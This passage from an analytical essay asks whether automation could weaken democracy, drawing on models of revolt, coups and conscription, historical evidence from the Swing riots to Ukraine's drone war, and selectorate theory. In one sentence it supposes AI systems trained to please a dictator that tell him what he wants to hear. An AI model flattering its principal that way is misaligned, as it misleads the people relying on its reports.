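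The model also predicts that people are most likely to win the vote when inequality is moderate. In a fairly equal country such as Singapore, people have little to gain from revolt. In a very unequal one, voters would take so much from the elite that it prefers repression to democracy, as it did for decades in El Salvador and in South Africa under apartheid. If automation makes dictatorships much more unequal, their rulers would have more reason to resist democracy, even though their subjects would want it more.

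### Strikes and coups

Strikers can also force concessions without seizing anything. In April 1893, after the Belgian parliament rejected votes for all men, the Labor Party called a general strike. Within about a week parliament conceded the vote to all men, but gave extra votes to those with property or education. A second general strike in 1902 to abolish the extra votes failed. Men got equal votes only after the First World War.

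Strikes don't always serve democracy. In December 2002, managers of Venezuela's state oil company and their allies began a strike that crippled the economy for two months. They were trying to pressure Hugo Chávez, the elected president, but he stayed in office. Acemoglu and Robinson use the strike to show how briefly strikers' power lasts, since these strikers were also hurting themselves and their families.

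Elites can also use force against a democracy that already exists. In the model, a coup pays if it would destroy a smaller fraction of the elite's income than voters take in taxes. As a formula, it pays when:

c < [t(s − n) + nW]/s

Here c is the fraction of income that the coup destroys, t is the tax rate that voters choose, s is again the elite's share of income, n is its share of the population, and W is the fraction of output that taxation wastes. In the example, s is 0.5 and n is 0.1. If W is zero, a tax of 37.5 percent, shared equally among everyone, moves 15 from the elite to the other citizens. That is 30 percent of the elite's income, so the elite gains from a coup if it destroys less than 30 percent of income.

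Voters can try to prevent a coup by cutting taxes, but they have a commitment problem too, because they could raise taxes again once the danger had passed. Suppose there is an even chance that they would. A promise to abolish the tax would then be worth 42.5 to the elite, halfway between the 35 it keeps under full taxation and the 50 it would keep with no tax. A coup that destroyed 20 percent of the elite's income would leave it with 40, so a tax cut could prevent it. A coup that destroyed 10 percent would leave it with 45, so even a promise to abolish the tax would not prevent it.

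Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy that survives by making such concessions semiconsolidated. They cite research on El Salvador in the 1990s, where parties representing the majority offered voters less redistribution because they feared provoking a coup. Such concessions are a form of hollowing out. Drutman and Mounk left open what would determine whether a democracy is hollowed out or breaks down. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it depends on how much damage a coup would do. As that damage falls, voters first lose influence over taxes and then lose the vote altogether.

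Strikes are one source of that cost. In March 1920, the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup in Berlin, collapsed within days, largely because of a general strike. In the simple economy described earlier, a total strike cost owners 60 percent of their income at first, but only 13 percent after capital had grown a hundredfold. If voters were taking 30 percent of owners' income, a strike would deter a coup at first but not after that growth.

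The comparison leaves out other things that deter plotters, such as the risk of prison and the difficulty of finding people to obey them. It also assumes that the elite acts as a single group. But it shows how automation could endanger an existing democracy even if no one became more hostile to voters.

### The historical evidence

In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarize studies of Europe, Africa and Britain and conclude that credible threats of revolution repeatedly led elites to reform in time to prevent one. The main difficulty for all such studies is that unrest and reform can share a cause. A weakening government, for example, may face more riots and also be more likely to give in.

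To get around this in Europe, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), looked at revolutionary events in neighboring countries. A rising in Paris could frighten the government in Brussels even if Belgium was quiet. Across 12 European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events abroad. The method deals with causes peculiar to one country, but news of a foreign revolution also spreads democratic ideas and encourages reformers, who might then win the vote by persuasion rather than through fear of revolt.

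The African study uses drought to estimate how riots affect democratic change, since drought can cause riots by making farmers poorer and driving them into crowded cities. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the researchers' article on Naked Capitalism, reports that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This estimate holds only if drought affects politics solely through riots. But drought also reduces tax revenue, leaving less money to pay soldiers and political allies, which could weaken a dictator even if nobody rioted.

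The most detailed test concerns the Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats in the British parliament to growing industrial cities and extended the vote to more men with property. In March 1831, the House of Commons approved an early version by 302 votes to 301. Such a slim majority was unlikely to get the bill past the House of Lords, so the government called an election that was in effect a referendum on reform.

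During the preceding winter, farmworkers across southern and eastern England had burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. Many landowners and farmers had received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing." Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many were within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies, finding an average of 9.5. They then examined whether reform candidates did better where more riots had occurred nearby, taking into account earlier election results and local conditions such as the mix of jobs. Reformers' average share of the seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

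| Method | Estimated effect of the riots | Implied average gain for reformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing constituencies with more and fewer riots | 0.47 points per riot | 4.5 points |
| Matching similar constituencies | About 14 points where more than one riot took place | About 11 points |
| Using distance from the first riots | 2.53 points per riot | 24 points |

Aidt and Franck say that the smallest estimate accounts for about half of the reformers' gain, but multiplying that estimate by the average number of riots gives about a third of the gain.

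The largest estimate relies on how the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent. Places a few days' walk from Sevenoaks had more riots than places two weeks away, for reasons that presumably had little to do with local opinion about reform. But distance from Sevenoaks may be related to other things that affected the election. When Aidt and Franck also control for latitude and longitude, distance no longer predicts the number of riots well. Taken literally, the estimate of 24 points also means that reformers would have lost ground without the riots. This is possible, but the smaller estimates are easier to believe.

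The checks are more persuasive than any one estimate. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict how it had voted in 1826 or 1830, or how it would vote in 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometers away had no clear effect. Seeing the violence firsthand therefore probably changed some votes.

Those votes supported a reform that left the rioters without the vote. The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent but still excluded farmworkers. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would keep radical politicians from joining forces with the poor. The same government that proposed reform also sent troops against the rioters. In the basic model, elites either repress the people who threaten revolt or give them the vote, but in 1832 the elite repressed the rioters and enfranchised a different group.

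Supporters of reform also had motives other than fear. The leaders of the Whigs, the main party in favor of reform, had wanted a limited version long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, an earlier study by Aidt and Franck of how members of parliament voted on the bill, found that reform had some popular support. It found only limited evidence for modernization theory, which holds that economic development itself produces democracy.

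The Swing riots matter for the argument about AI because machines were already taking work from the rioters. Threshing grain by hand had kept many farmworkers employed through the winter, and the new machines needed far fewer people. The rioters still frightened landowners because they could burn barns at night. Making people's work unnecessary therefore isn't enough to remove this kind of leverage. Rulers must also be able to stop people from doing damage, which is the subject of premise 2.

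In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the history of each transition to or from democracy between 1980 and 2000. They found that conflict between elites and poorer citizens over the distribution of wealth played a part in just over half of the transitions to democracy. Many of these took place in very unequal countries, where Acemoglu and Robinson would expect repression. Such conflict played a part in fewer than a third of the cases in which democracy ended.

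The threat of revolt or strikes has therefore often led to democracy, but many countries became democratic without it. The finding about democracies that ended is a more serious problem for forecasts based on the coup condition. If most past coups had little to do with stopping the poor from taxing the rich, a growing conflict over AI wealth would add to older dangers, such as ambitious officers and rivalry between factions, and preventing that conflict would not remove them.

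### Other reasons to share power

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that elites sometimes widened the electorate to get better government for themselves. Suppose a town has £10,000 to spend and 100 voters. A candidate can win by promising 51 of them favors worth £196 each, beating a rival who offers a sewer worth £20 to each resident. With 2,000 voters, the same money provides only about £10 for each member of a bare majority, so the candidate who offers the sewer wins. Members of the elite who were left out of the favors, or who wanted protection from cholera, could therefore gain from letting more people vote. Lizzeri and Persico point to the growth of spending on water and sewers in nineteenth-century British towns.

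This motive doesn't depend on workers' leverage, so some of it could survive automation. Owners of robots would still catch infectious diseases and breathe the same air as everyone else. But they would no longer benefit from public schools that train their employees, and the very rich might buy clean surroundings for themselves. The motive also requires a large elite, many of whose members lose out under the existing system. If three companies owned most of the machines, they could agree to build a sewer without consulting anyone else. The theory also doesn't explain why everyone should get the vote, since 2,000 voters in a town of 20,000 are enough to make favors too expensive.

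In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the main conflict was between old and new elites. They argue that newly rich manufacturers and merchants feared the older elites would use their control of the state to tax or confiscate the new wealth, so they demanded a parliament that could restrain the state. Ansell and Samuels predict that democracy is more likely when industry makes incomes more unequal, because this inequality reflects the rise of new groups with wealth to protect. They predict that inequality in land makes democracy less likely, because it reflects the strength of the old elite. The Reform Act fits their account well, since the industrial cities gained seats and farmworkers gained nothing.

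If they are right, AI could create new supporters of limited government. Founders of AI companies in a dictatorship might want independent courts and an elected legislature to stop the ruler from seizing their firms. They would have less reason to want this if they could move abroad, or if the government and the companies depended on each other so closely that the owners already had a say. The founders would also have little need to extend the vote to people without property. In Europe, manufacturers sometimes needed workers to protest on their behalf, and workers could ask for the vote in return. Owners with automated factories and no need for protesters might settle for rights that protected only themselves.

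Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, attributes democracy to economic changes that made the rich less afraid of voters. Early factories relied on unskilled, badly paid workers. In Britain, labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, and elites would extend the vote only to fairly prosperous people with moderate demands. Twentieth-century factories needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines, and wages rose. In the American car industry, the average annual wage increased from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to lose from letting everyone vote.

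The timing fits only roughly. By Boix's count, about a fifth of independent states held competitive elections in which all men could vote in 1914, and 42 percent did after the First World War. Wages did not change nearly as much in those few years, so the war probably mattered. By 1940, democratic breakdowns and conquest had cut the number of these countries from 28 to 13.

Boix's reasoning gives reason to worry about automation. In the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of American income falls to 45 percent. Boix gives the same figure for Britain in 1845, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. But average income also matters in his account. A rich country can compensate people who lose their jobs without taking much from anyone else, and he stresses that governments can choose to do so. If the government shared some of the gains, even the poorest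 citizens of a country as rich as the one in that scenario would be far better off than a Manchester mill worker in 1845.

In an earlier book, *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Boix added that elites fear voters less when they can move their wealth abroad, because voters then have to keep taxes low to stop it from leaving. A company can copy a trained AI model to another country in hours, but it can't move a data center or its power plant. If most of AI's value lay in the software, owners might tolerate elections because voters could take so little from them. Democracy would be safer from a coup, but voters would have less influence over how to distribute the gains from AI.

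Daniel Treisman, in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), doubts that most rulers chose democracy for any of these reasons. He reviewed democratic transitions since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice could explain at most about a third of them. In about two thirds, rulers made a mistake while trying to keep power. They called elections they expected to win, started wars and lost them, ignored protests until it was too late, or began small reforms and lost control of them.

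His figure doesn't necessarily contradict Haggard and Kaufman's, because the two studies cover different periods and address different questions. If a dictator dismisses a wave of strikes and the strikers then bring him down, Haggard and Kaufman could count the case as a conflict over wealth, while Treisman would count it as a mistake. Judgments about mistakes also depend partly on hindsight. A ruler who offers elections to calm a crowd looks shrewd or foolish depending on whether his party wins.

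Automation might prevent some mistakes. A dictator with better information about public opinion would be less likely to call an election he was going to lose, although officials, or AI systems trained to please him, might tell him what he wanted to hear. But a mistake threatens a dictator's hold on power only if other people can take advantage of it. In 1988, the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, expecting to win, held a referendum on whether he should stay in power. He lost, and when he sought emergency powers that night, the other commanders in his junta refused. A ruler whose forces obeyed him automatically could make the same mistake and stay in office.

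## Whether mass armies won people political rights

Rulers have also needed ordinary people for protection against other rulers. A king who wants 200,000 men to hold off a neighbor has to get them to the front and then get them to fight. If kings had to offer political rights in return for this service, later rulers with armies of machines would not need to.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave this idea its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His central measure was the military participation ratio, the fraction of a population that serves in the armed forces or that the state can call up. Andreski argued that societies become more equal when winning wars requires a high ratio, and less equal when a few expensively equipped specialists, such as armored knights, can win them. His claim was mainly about wealth and privilege, which soldiers can gain without gaining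 a vote. For example, in the Chinese state of Qin in the fourth and third centuries BC, peasants earned land and titles by killing enemies in battle but had no say in government.

### Why soldiers might insist on the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, explain why land, titles or money might not be enough. In their model, a rich elite conscripts poorer citizens. Officers can march a man to the front, but they can't always tell whether he is fighting hard. He will do so only if he expects a reward that he could lose by shirking:

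pB ≥ e

Here p is the chance that officers catch a shirker, B is the value of the future benefits he loses if caught, and e is the burden on him of the danger and effort of fighting. If officers catch one shirker in four, B has to be at least four times e.

Most of those benefits would come after the war, when the elite no longer needs him. This is the same commitment problem that made promises to rioters hard to believe. What keeps the elite honest here is fear of the next war, in which citizens it had cheated would refuse to fight. In simplified form, the elite keeps its word when:

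g ≤ xh

The benefits cost the elite a fraction g of its income each year, and defeat would permanently cost it a fraction h. The number x, between 0 and 1, is higher the sooner the elite expects another war.

Suppose the chance of war is 50 percent in the year after a war ends and 2 percent a year in settled peace. If the elite values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, x is about 0.576 just after a war and 0.262 in settled peace. Suppose also that soldiers will fight only for benefits that cost the elite 20 percent of its income.

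| Share of its income the elite would lose in a defeat | What the elite does |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 35% | Offers nothing and risks defeat |
| 35% to 76% | Promises the vote during the war and grants it afterward |
| More than 76% | Pays its soldiers and keeps power |

In the middle row, the elite is frightened enough just after a war to keep a promise of elections. Soldiers know that this fear would not last long enough to keep the elite paying benefits through decades of peace. The vote gives them power over taxes while the elite is still frightened enough to grant it.

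Ticchi and Vindigni apply this only to mass armies. If a small professional force or a fleet of machines could win the war, the elite would offer nothing, however dangerous the enemy. The model therefore gives a reason to think that automated armies would stop new democracies from arising. It can't help settle whether existing democracies would survive, because Ticchi and Vindigni assume that an elite can never take democracy back after granting it.

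### Money and manpower

*Forged Through Fire* (Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, 2017) traces the bargain between rulers and soldiers from ancient Athens to the present. A Marginal Revolution blog post about the book (2017) quotes its thesis that modern democratic republics came from wars that "required both manpower and money." A ruler who can hire mercenaries needs money, so he has to bargain with merchants and landowners, who want parliaments and secure property. But if he needs his own population to fight, he has to offer something to the poor.

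In the fifteenth century, Swiss infantry beat armored knights with long pikes, and several of the mountain cantons governed themselves through open-air assemblies of male citizens. French kings then hired Swiss pikemen, but France remained a monarchy.

According to their publisher's summary, Ferejohn and Rosenbluth also find that democracy "quickly disintegrated" when elites no longer needed citizens to defend them, a claim that bears directly on premise 4. The ancient cases do not clearly support this claim. Athens still relied on its citizens to fight when Macedonia defeated it in 322 BC and restricted its democracy. The Roman Republic fell to generals whose soldiers were as necessary as ever but looked to their commanders for land and pay.

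A closer case comes from the United States. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the Civil War, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, Southern states drove them from the polls with violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Military service had helped Black men win the vote, but not keep it. Southern farms depended on Black workers throughout this period, so being needed as workers did not protect their vote either.

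### How technology changed the size of armies

Armies of millions were possible only for a short time. Before railways, wagons could not carry enough food for a very large army, so armies lived off the land they crossed and had to keep moving or starve. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected figures on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 to find out how much this limit mattered.

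| Century | Average army in war years | Average share of the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues found that mobilization across the great powers rose by 2.1 percent of the population after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways. Each additional 1,000 kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. They found no clear rise after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army because France called the whole nation to arms in 1793. A country that can destroy a distant bridge with one missile has less need to send a division to capture it, and mobilization fell by 2 percent of the population after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical.

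The evidence is stronger for railways than for missiles. States preparing for war might have built more track, which would exaggerate the effect of railways, but Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that such states tended to nationalize their railways without building more. They offer no similar evidence for missiles. The data include few wars involving great powers after 1970, and substituting nuclear weapons for cruise missiles gives similar results, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out both world wars also changes the findings.

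Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies at war put about 1.3 percent more of their population in uniform than other states did. This fits the idea that people fight more willingly for a government they can vote out, which would mean that rights helped produce large armies. The argument about AI depends on the reverse, that large armies produced rights.

### Wars, votes and taxes

The timing of reform in Europe looks like good evidence that mass armies won people political rights. Britain mobilized 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13 percent of its population. It introduced conscription in 1916 and in 1918 removed the property requirements that had kept many men from voting. Ticchi and Vindigni list nine continental European countries that adopted universal suffrage during or soon after a world war.

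But four of the nine, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, adopted it around the time of the First World War even though they stayed out of the war. They kept soldiers ready to defend their neutrality, so military need may have played some part. Fear of revolution is at least as likely an explanation in Sweden, where the government agreed to equal voting in the weeks after the German monarchy fell in November 1918.

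The wider record from 1817 to 2000 supports a narrow version of the claim. Where some men still lacked the vote, a country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending it to poorer men in a given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. These estimates account for differences in income, urbanization and land ownership, but they rest on only 47 extensions. Conscription had no similar relationship with votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted, which makes it less likely that war simply made politics more open in general.

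Sending conscripts to war seems to have helped men win the vote, but conscription did not make other democratic reforms more likely, such as making governments answer to parliaments. Democracies with conscript armies were also no less likely to suffer coups or break down in other ways. In Argentina, which had conscription for most of the twentieth century, the armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

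Wars also led to heavier taxes on the rich. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that the largest increases came with the mass wars of the twentieth century, while extending the vote had much less effect by itself. They attribute the wartime increases to an argument common at the time, that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, fairness required it to tax the rich more heavily.

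In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, but had fallen to 25 percent by 1925. British men, by contrast, kept the votes they had gained in 1918. This fits Ticchi and Vindigni's reasoning, since a legislature can reverse a tax increase much more easily than it can take the vote from millions of people.

### Conscripts without rights and voters without armies

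Prussia made military service universal in 1813, though wealthier families found ways to avoid it. To build its new army, the monarchy freed serfs and made other social and economic reforms, but it gave up little political power. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia weighted votes by taxes paid, so a small number of rich men had as much say in state elections as the poor majority.

Ticchi and Vindigni's theory can explain why Prussia did not extend the vote. Napoleon had nearly destroyed the country, and an elite facing such a threat can make believable promises without holding elections. But Britain also faced a very dangerous enemy in 1918 and did extend the vote. The theory can fit either result unless somebody measures the threat separately from the outcome.

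Russia made military service universal in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906, after defeat by Japan and a revolution. The Soviet Union put about 34 million people in uniform during the Second World War, but its ballots listed only one approved candidate. Soviet military courts sentenced more than 150,000 soldiers to death. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, a soldier who shirks loses only his future benefits, but a state willing to shoot deserters can make fighting the safer choice without offering any benefits. Many Soviet soldiers also had reason to fight whatever they thought of Stalin, because the invaders were murdering civilians on a vast scale.

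Present-day Russia has mostly paid for its soldiers. After an unpopular call-up of 300,000 men in September 2022, it recruited volunteers for the war in Ukraine with signing bonuses that in some regions exceeded a year's average pay. It also recruited prisoners by offering pardons, and North Korea sent troops. The government needed soldiers badly for years but made no political concessions to get them. Like the farmers who grew grain in earlier ages, the soldiers were necessary but had little leverage. The military participation ratio is therefore a poor guide to rights unless people can refuse to serve, or fight badly, without ruinous consequences.

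Some democracies have no army. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has held free elections since. Its 1949 constitution confirmed the decision and gave women the vote, so the country enfranchised half its adults just as it stopped needing soldiers. Iceland has a coast guard but has had no standing army since becoming a republic in 1944.

Costa Rica and Iceland are both small and have had powerful allies. When rebels backed by Nicaragua invaded Costa Rica in 1955, the United States sold it four fighter planes, and Iceland belongs to NATO, the Western military alliance. The larger difference from an automated future is that nobody in Costa Rica controls an army of any kind. Its history shows that people can keep the vote without serving as soldiers, but not that they could keep it under a government with a powerful army that did not need them.

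### After the draft

The end of conscription in richer democracies comes closer to testing whether voters need to be soldiers to keep their political rights. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, France and Spain in 2001, Italy in 2005 and Germany in 2011.

None of these countries then took the vote from people it no longer planned to draft. In 1971, with the draft nearly over, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, largely because it had been sending men to Vietnam who were too young to vote. Eighteen-year-olds have kept that right for more than half a century without a draft. Hungary ended conscription in 2004 and its elections became much less fair after 2010, but the same thing happened in Turkey, which kept conscription. These cases count against any claim that people quickly lose voting rights when the draft ends.

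The end of conscription in the United States and Europe is weaker evidence about full automation. The United States still needed more than a million people in uniform and had to persuade them to volunteer. Since 1980 it has also required young men to register so that it can resume the draft. Most other citizens still worked and paid taxes, so only their leverage as potential soldiers had declined. European governments ended conscription because they felt safe, whereas a government that automates its army out of fear of a rival might behave differently.

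Voters could also have lost influence without losing their rights. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth worry that drones reduce the need for manpower and so give politicians less reason to listen to voters. The top rate of American income tax fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988, as Scheve and Stasavage would expect once memories of shared wartime sacrifice had faded. But Congress had already cut the rate from 91 percent to 70 percent in the mid-1960s, while the country was still drafting men. Inflation, slow growth and competition for mobile capital could also explain the later cuts.

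### How many people war still needs

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested how far machines can replace soldiers in a large war between states. By early 2025, small drones were causing most casualties on both sides. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only flying drones and ground robots.

People still controlled nearly all of these machines from a distance. The most common form of autonomy was software that held a drone on its target for the last few hundred meters, after jamming had cut off the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A drone unit still needed pilots, mechanics, people to prepare the explosives, and drivers to bring supplies under fire.

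Drones did not make the armies small either. In January 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's forces numbered 880,000. That is about 3 percent of the roughly 30 million people in government-held territory, close to the twentieth-century average that Onorato and colleagues found for great powers at war. In 2024, Ukraine had lowered its minimum mobilization age from 27 to 25 because it was short of infantry. Drones could stop an attack, but soldiers still had to hold the trenches, often for weeks because drones made it dangerous to relieve them. Drones may still have saved labor, since Ukraine might have needed many more soldiers without them.

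Building weapons also takes people. In early 2024, Ukrainian officials counted about 300,000 workers at around 500 arms companies, and small workshops assembled many of the drones by hand. Such workers could in principle have leverage over the state. But at Alabuga, a large Russian drone factory, managers filled jobs with teenage students and with young women recruited from Africa, who had little power to demand anything from the Russian state.

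Ukraine's politics shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of needing soldiers. Because of martial law, the government postponed the presidential election due in 2024. In July 2025, parliament weakened two anti-corruption agencies, then restored their independence nine days later after street protests. A government short of soldiers had good reason not to anger the public, but it also depended on money from the European Union, which had objected to the weakening of the agencies too.

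Elsewhere in Europe, conscription has been coming back. Lithuania restored it in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2024, and Croatia began calling up men for two months of basic training in 2026. Denmark extended its draft lottery to women in 2025. Since January 2026, Germany has required 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, though service remains voluntary unless parliament decides otherwise. Governments would have little reason to do this if they expected machines to replace soldiers soon.

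In democracies, potential recruits can already vote, so their governments can't offer them the vote as a reward for enlisting. Germany offers money instead, with starting pay of about €2,600 a month. A government's need for soldiers may therefore have less effect on whether people have rights than on what they can get by threatening not to enlist.

Von Knebel predicts that exchanging the vote for conscription will become obsolete once machines do most of the fighting, but does not expect drones to replace soldiers entirely in the near term. How soon machines take over the fighting may depend on the kind of war. In the comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about drones and political power, one reader points out that China could win a war for control of the Pacific by destroying American ships and the industry behind them, without occupying any of the United States.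 Machines could do much of that work. Another reader replies that bombing can weaken a state, but taking over a country still requires large numbers of riflemen and some acceptance by its people.

The second reader's argument assumes that the invader wants a working society. An invader that wants only a mine or a port, and is willing to kill or expel everyone nearby, does not need anyone's acceptance. The argument also concerns foreign invaders, so it shows that states will still need infantry for conquest, but not that they will need their whole population for defense.

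### Whether cheap drones could spread power

Drones might also make ordinary people more dangerous to governments. A small attack drone cost about $500 in Ukraine, roughly as much as a rifle, and could destroy a tank worth several million dollars. Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks if the best soldier is a young engineer with a drone, states will have to win the loyalty of a large class of skilled people. Von Knebel also mentions a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to groups outside government within two decades, which could give rulers a new reason to share power.

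An essay in UnHerd is more skeptical. It draws on the historian Carroll Quigley's theory that cheap weapons amateurs can use, such as muskets, spread political power, while expensive weapons for specialists concentrate it. The essay points out that states have been almost the only users of drones in large numbers, because they can draw on mass production, even though drones resemble muskets under Quigley's theory. It also predicts that governments will be able to trace attackers.

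The war in Myanmar offers some support for both views. In 2023, resistance forces used converted commercial drones to help capture towns and army bases from the military government. The army then acquired more drones and jamming equipment, largely from China and Russia, and by late 2025 it had retaken several of the towns.

A weapon's price may matter less than how many people are needed to use it. Suppose 100,000 citizens oppose a government with 1,000 loyal supporters. If everyone has one rifle, the citizens have a hundred times as many guns. Now suppose both sides use autonomous drones that cost $500 each, and one person can launch thousands of them. If the government can spend $50 million and the citizens $5 million, the government has 100,000 drones and the citizens have 10,000. The drones are as cheap as the rifles, but military strength now depends on money instead of the number of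 people on each side. Cheap drones would therefore spread power much more if each needed a skilled pilot than if they flew themselves, and AI is making drones more autonomous.

Theories that explain politics by weapons have a poor record. UnHerd blames tanks, aircraft and rockets for a shift of power from elected legislatures to officials and judges since the world wars. Yet in the same period Spain, Portugal, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Eastern Europe became democracies, although their governments had tanks and aircraft that citizens could not match. UnHerd says the governments that faced revolutions from 1989 lacked the will to crush the rebels. But even if they had given the order, the tank crews would also have had to be willing to carry it out.

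## What changes when machines replace soldiers and police

A tank crew's willingness to follow orders matters because a ruler can do very little violence alone. A president who wants to jail 10,000 opponents needs people to find, arrest and guard them. Any of these people can refuse, resign, work slowly or warn the targets. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of 16 million, and it still relied on well over 100,000 informers. In the revolt model, an elite can repress its opponents if it has enough resources, but real governments also have to persuade armed people to carry out the repression.

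Coup plotters also have to win soldiers over. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers caught up in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to look as if they have already won. In August 1991, commanders of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Plotters would not have to persuade machines that obey whoever controls them.

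### How many supporters a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built a general theory around this dependence. In their terms, the selectorate is the people who could have a say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the supporters the ruler needs to stay in office. The coalition is roughly half the voters in a democracy, but it may be a few thousand officers and officials in a military dictatorship.

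A supporter compares staying loyal with backing a rival. The rival can offer the whole budget in the first year, but may then choose different supporters from the selectorate. If W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate, someone who switches sides has a W/S chance of still being on the payroll later. Suppose supporters value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. In a simplified version of the theory, the smallest share of the budget that keeps them loyal is:

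share = 1/(20 − 19W/S)

The table applies this to a budget of $1 billion a year.

| The ruler needs | Chosen from | Share of the budget | Value to each supporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million voters | 10 million voters | 9.5% | $19 |
| 10,000 officers and officials | 100,000 candidates | 5.5% | $5,500 |
| 10 technicians | 100,000 people who could learn the job | 5.0% | $5 million |
| 9 technicians | The 10 who have access to the machines | 34.5% | $38 million |

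A government that has to satisfy 5 million voters would waste its $95 million by handing out $19 to each. It does better to build roads or hospitals, which everyone can use and may be worth far more than $19 to each voter. A ruler who needs only 10 technicians can make them rich, and no public hospital is worth $5 million a year to any of them. As the number of necessary supporters shrinks, the ruler has less reason to spend on anyone else.

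In the last row, however, only ten people have access to the machines and the ruler needs nine of them. Each can be nearly certain that a rival would need them too, so together they can demand a third of the budget. Automation could therefore make a ruler more dependent on a few people while making everyone else dispensable. The public would benefit only if those few used their position on its behalf. The ruler would also have a strong reason to train replacements, or to become the only person who can command the machines.

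The theory has had a mixed reception. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the book's statistical support weakens after proper adjustment for other features of democracy, because countries with large coalitions also tend to have free newspapers and independent courts. The theory also treats supporters as people who compare payments, so it doesn't account for soldiers who may refuse an order because they think it is wrong or because their sister is in the crowd.

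### Whether refusal decides the outcome

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, large-scale defection by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. They counted only systematic breakdowns in carrying out orders as defection.

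"Quadrupled" probably refers to odds, given the statistical method, which would make the effect smaller than it sounds. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 25 percent chance of success has odds of 1 to 3. Quadrupling those odds gives 4 to 3, or a 57 percent chance. That is still a large difference, but defections may not have caused all of it. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, and soldiers often abandon a government because it is already losing.

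A direct test found that peaceful campaigns did not win over significantly more soldiers than armed ones. The researchers had expected them to, since deserting is less dangerous when the other side isn't shooting. The data therefore provide stronger evidence that defection matters than they do for any theory of how to bring it about.

Stephan and Chenoweth also concede that their list probably leans toward successes, because movements that governments crushed early seldom leave a record. This bias matters here because surveillance makes early arrests easier. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley have questioned the label "nonviolent." In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), they found that protesters in many supposedly peaceful transitions to democracy had rioted or attacked police stations.

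Such campaigns have recently become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 percent of nonviolent revolutions succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34 percent after 2010. Armed uprisings did even worse, at 8 percent. The average peak size of nonviolent campaigns also fell, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010.

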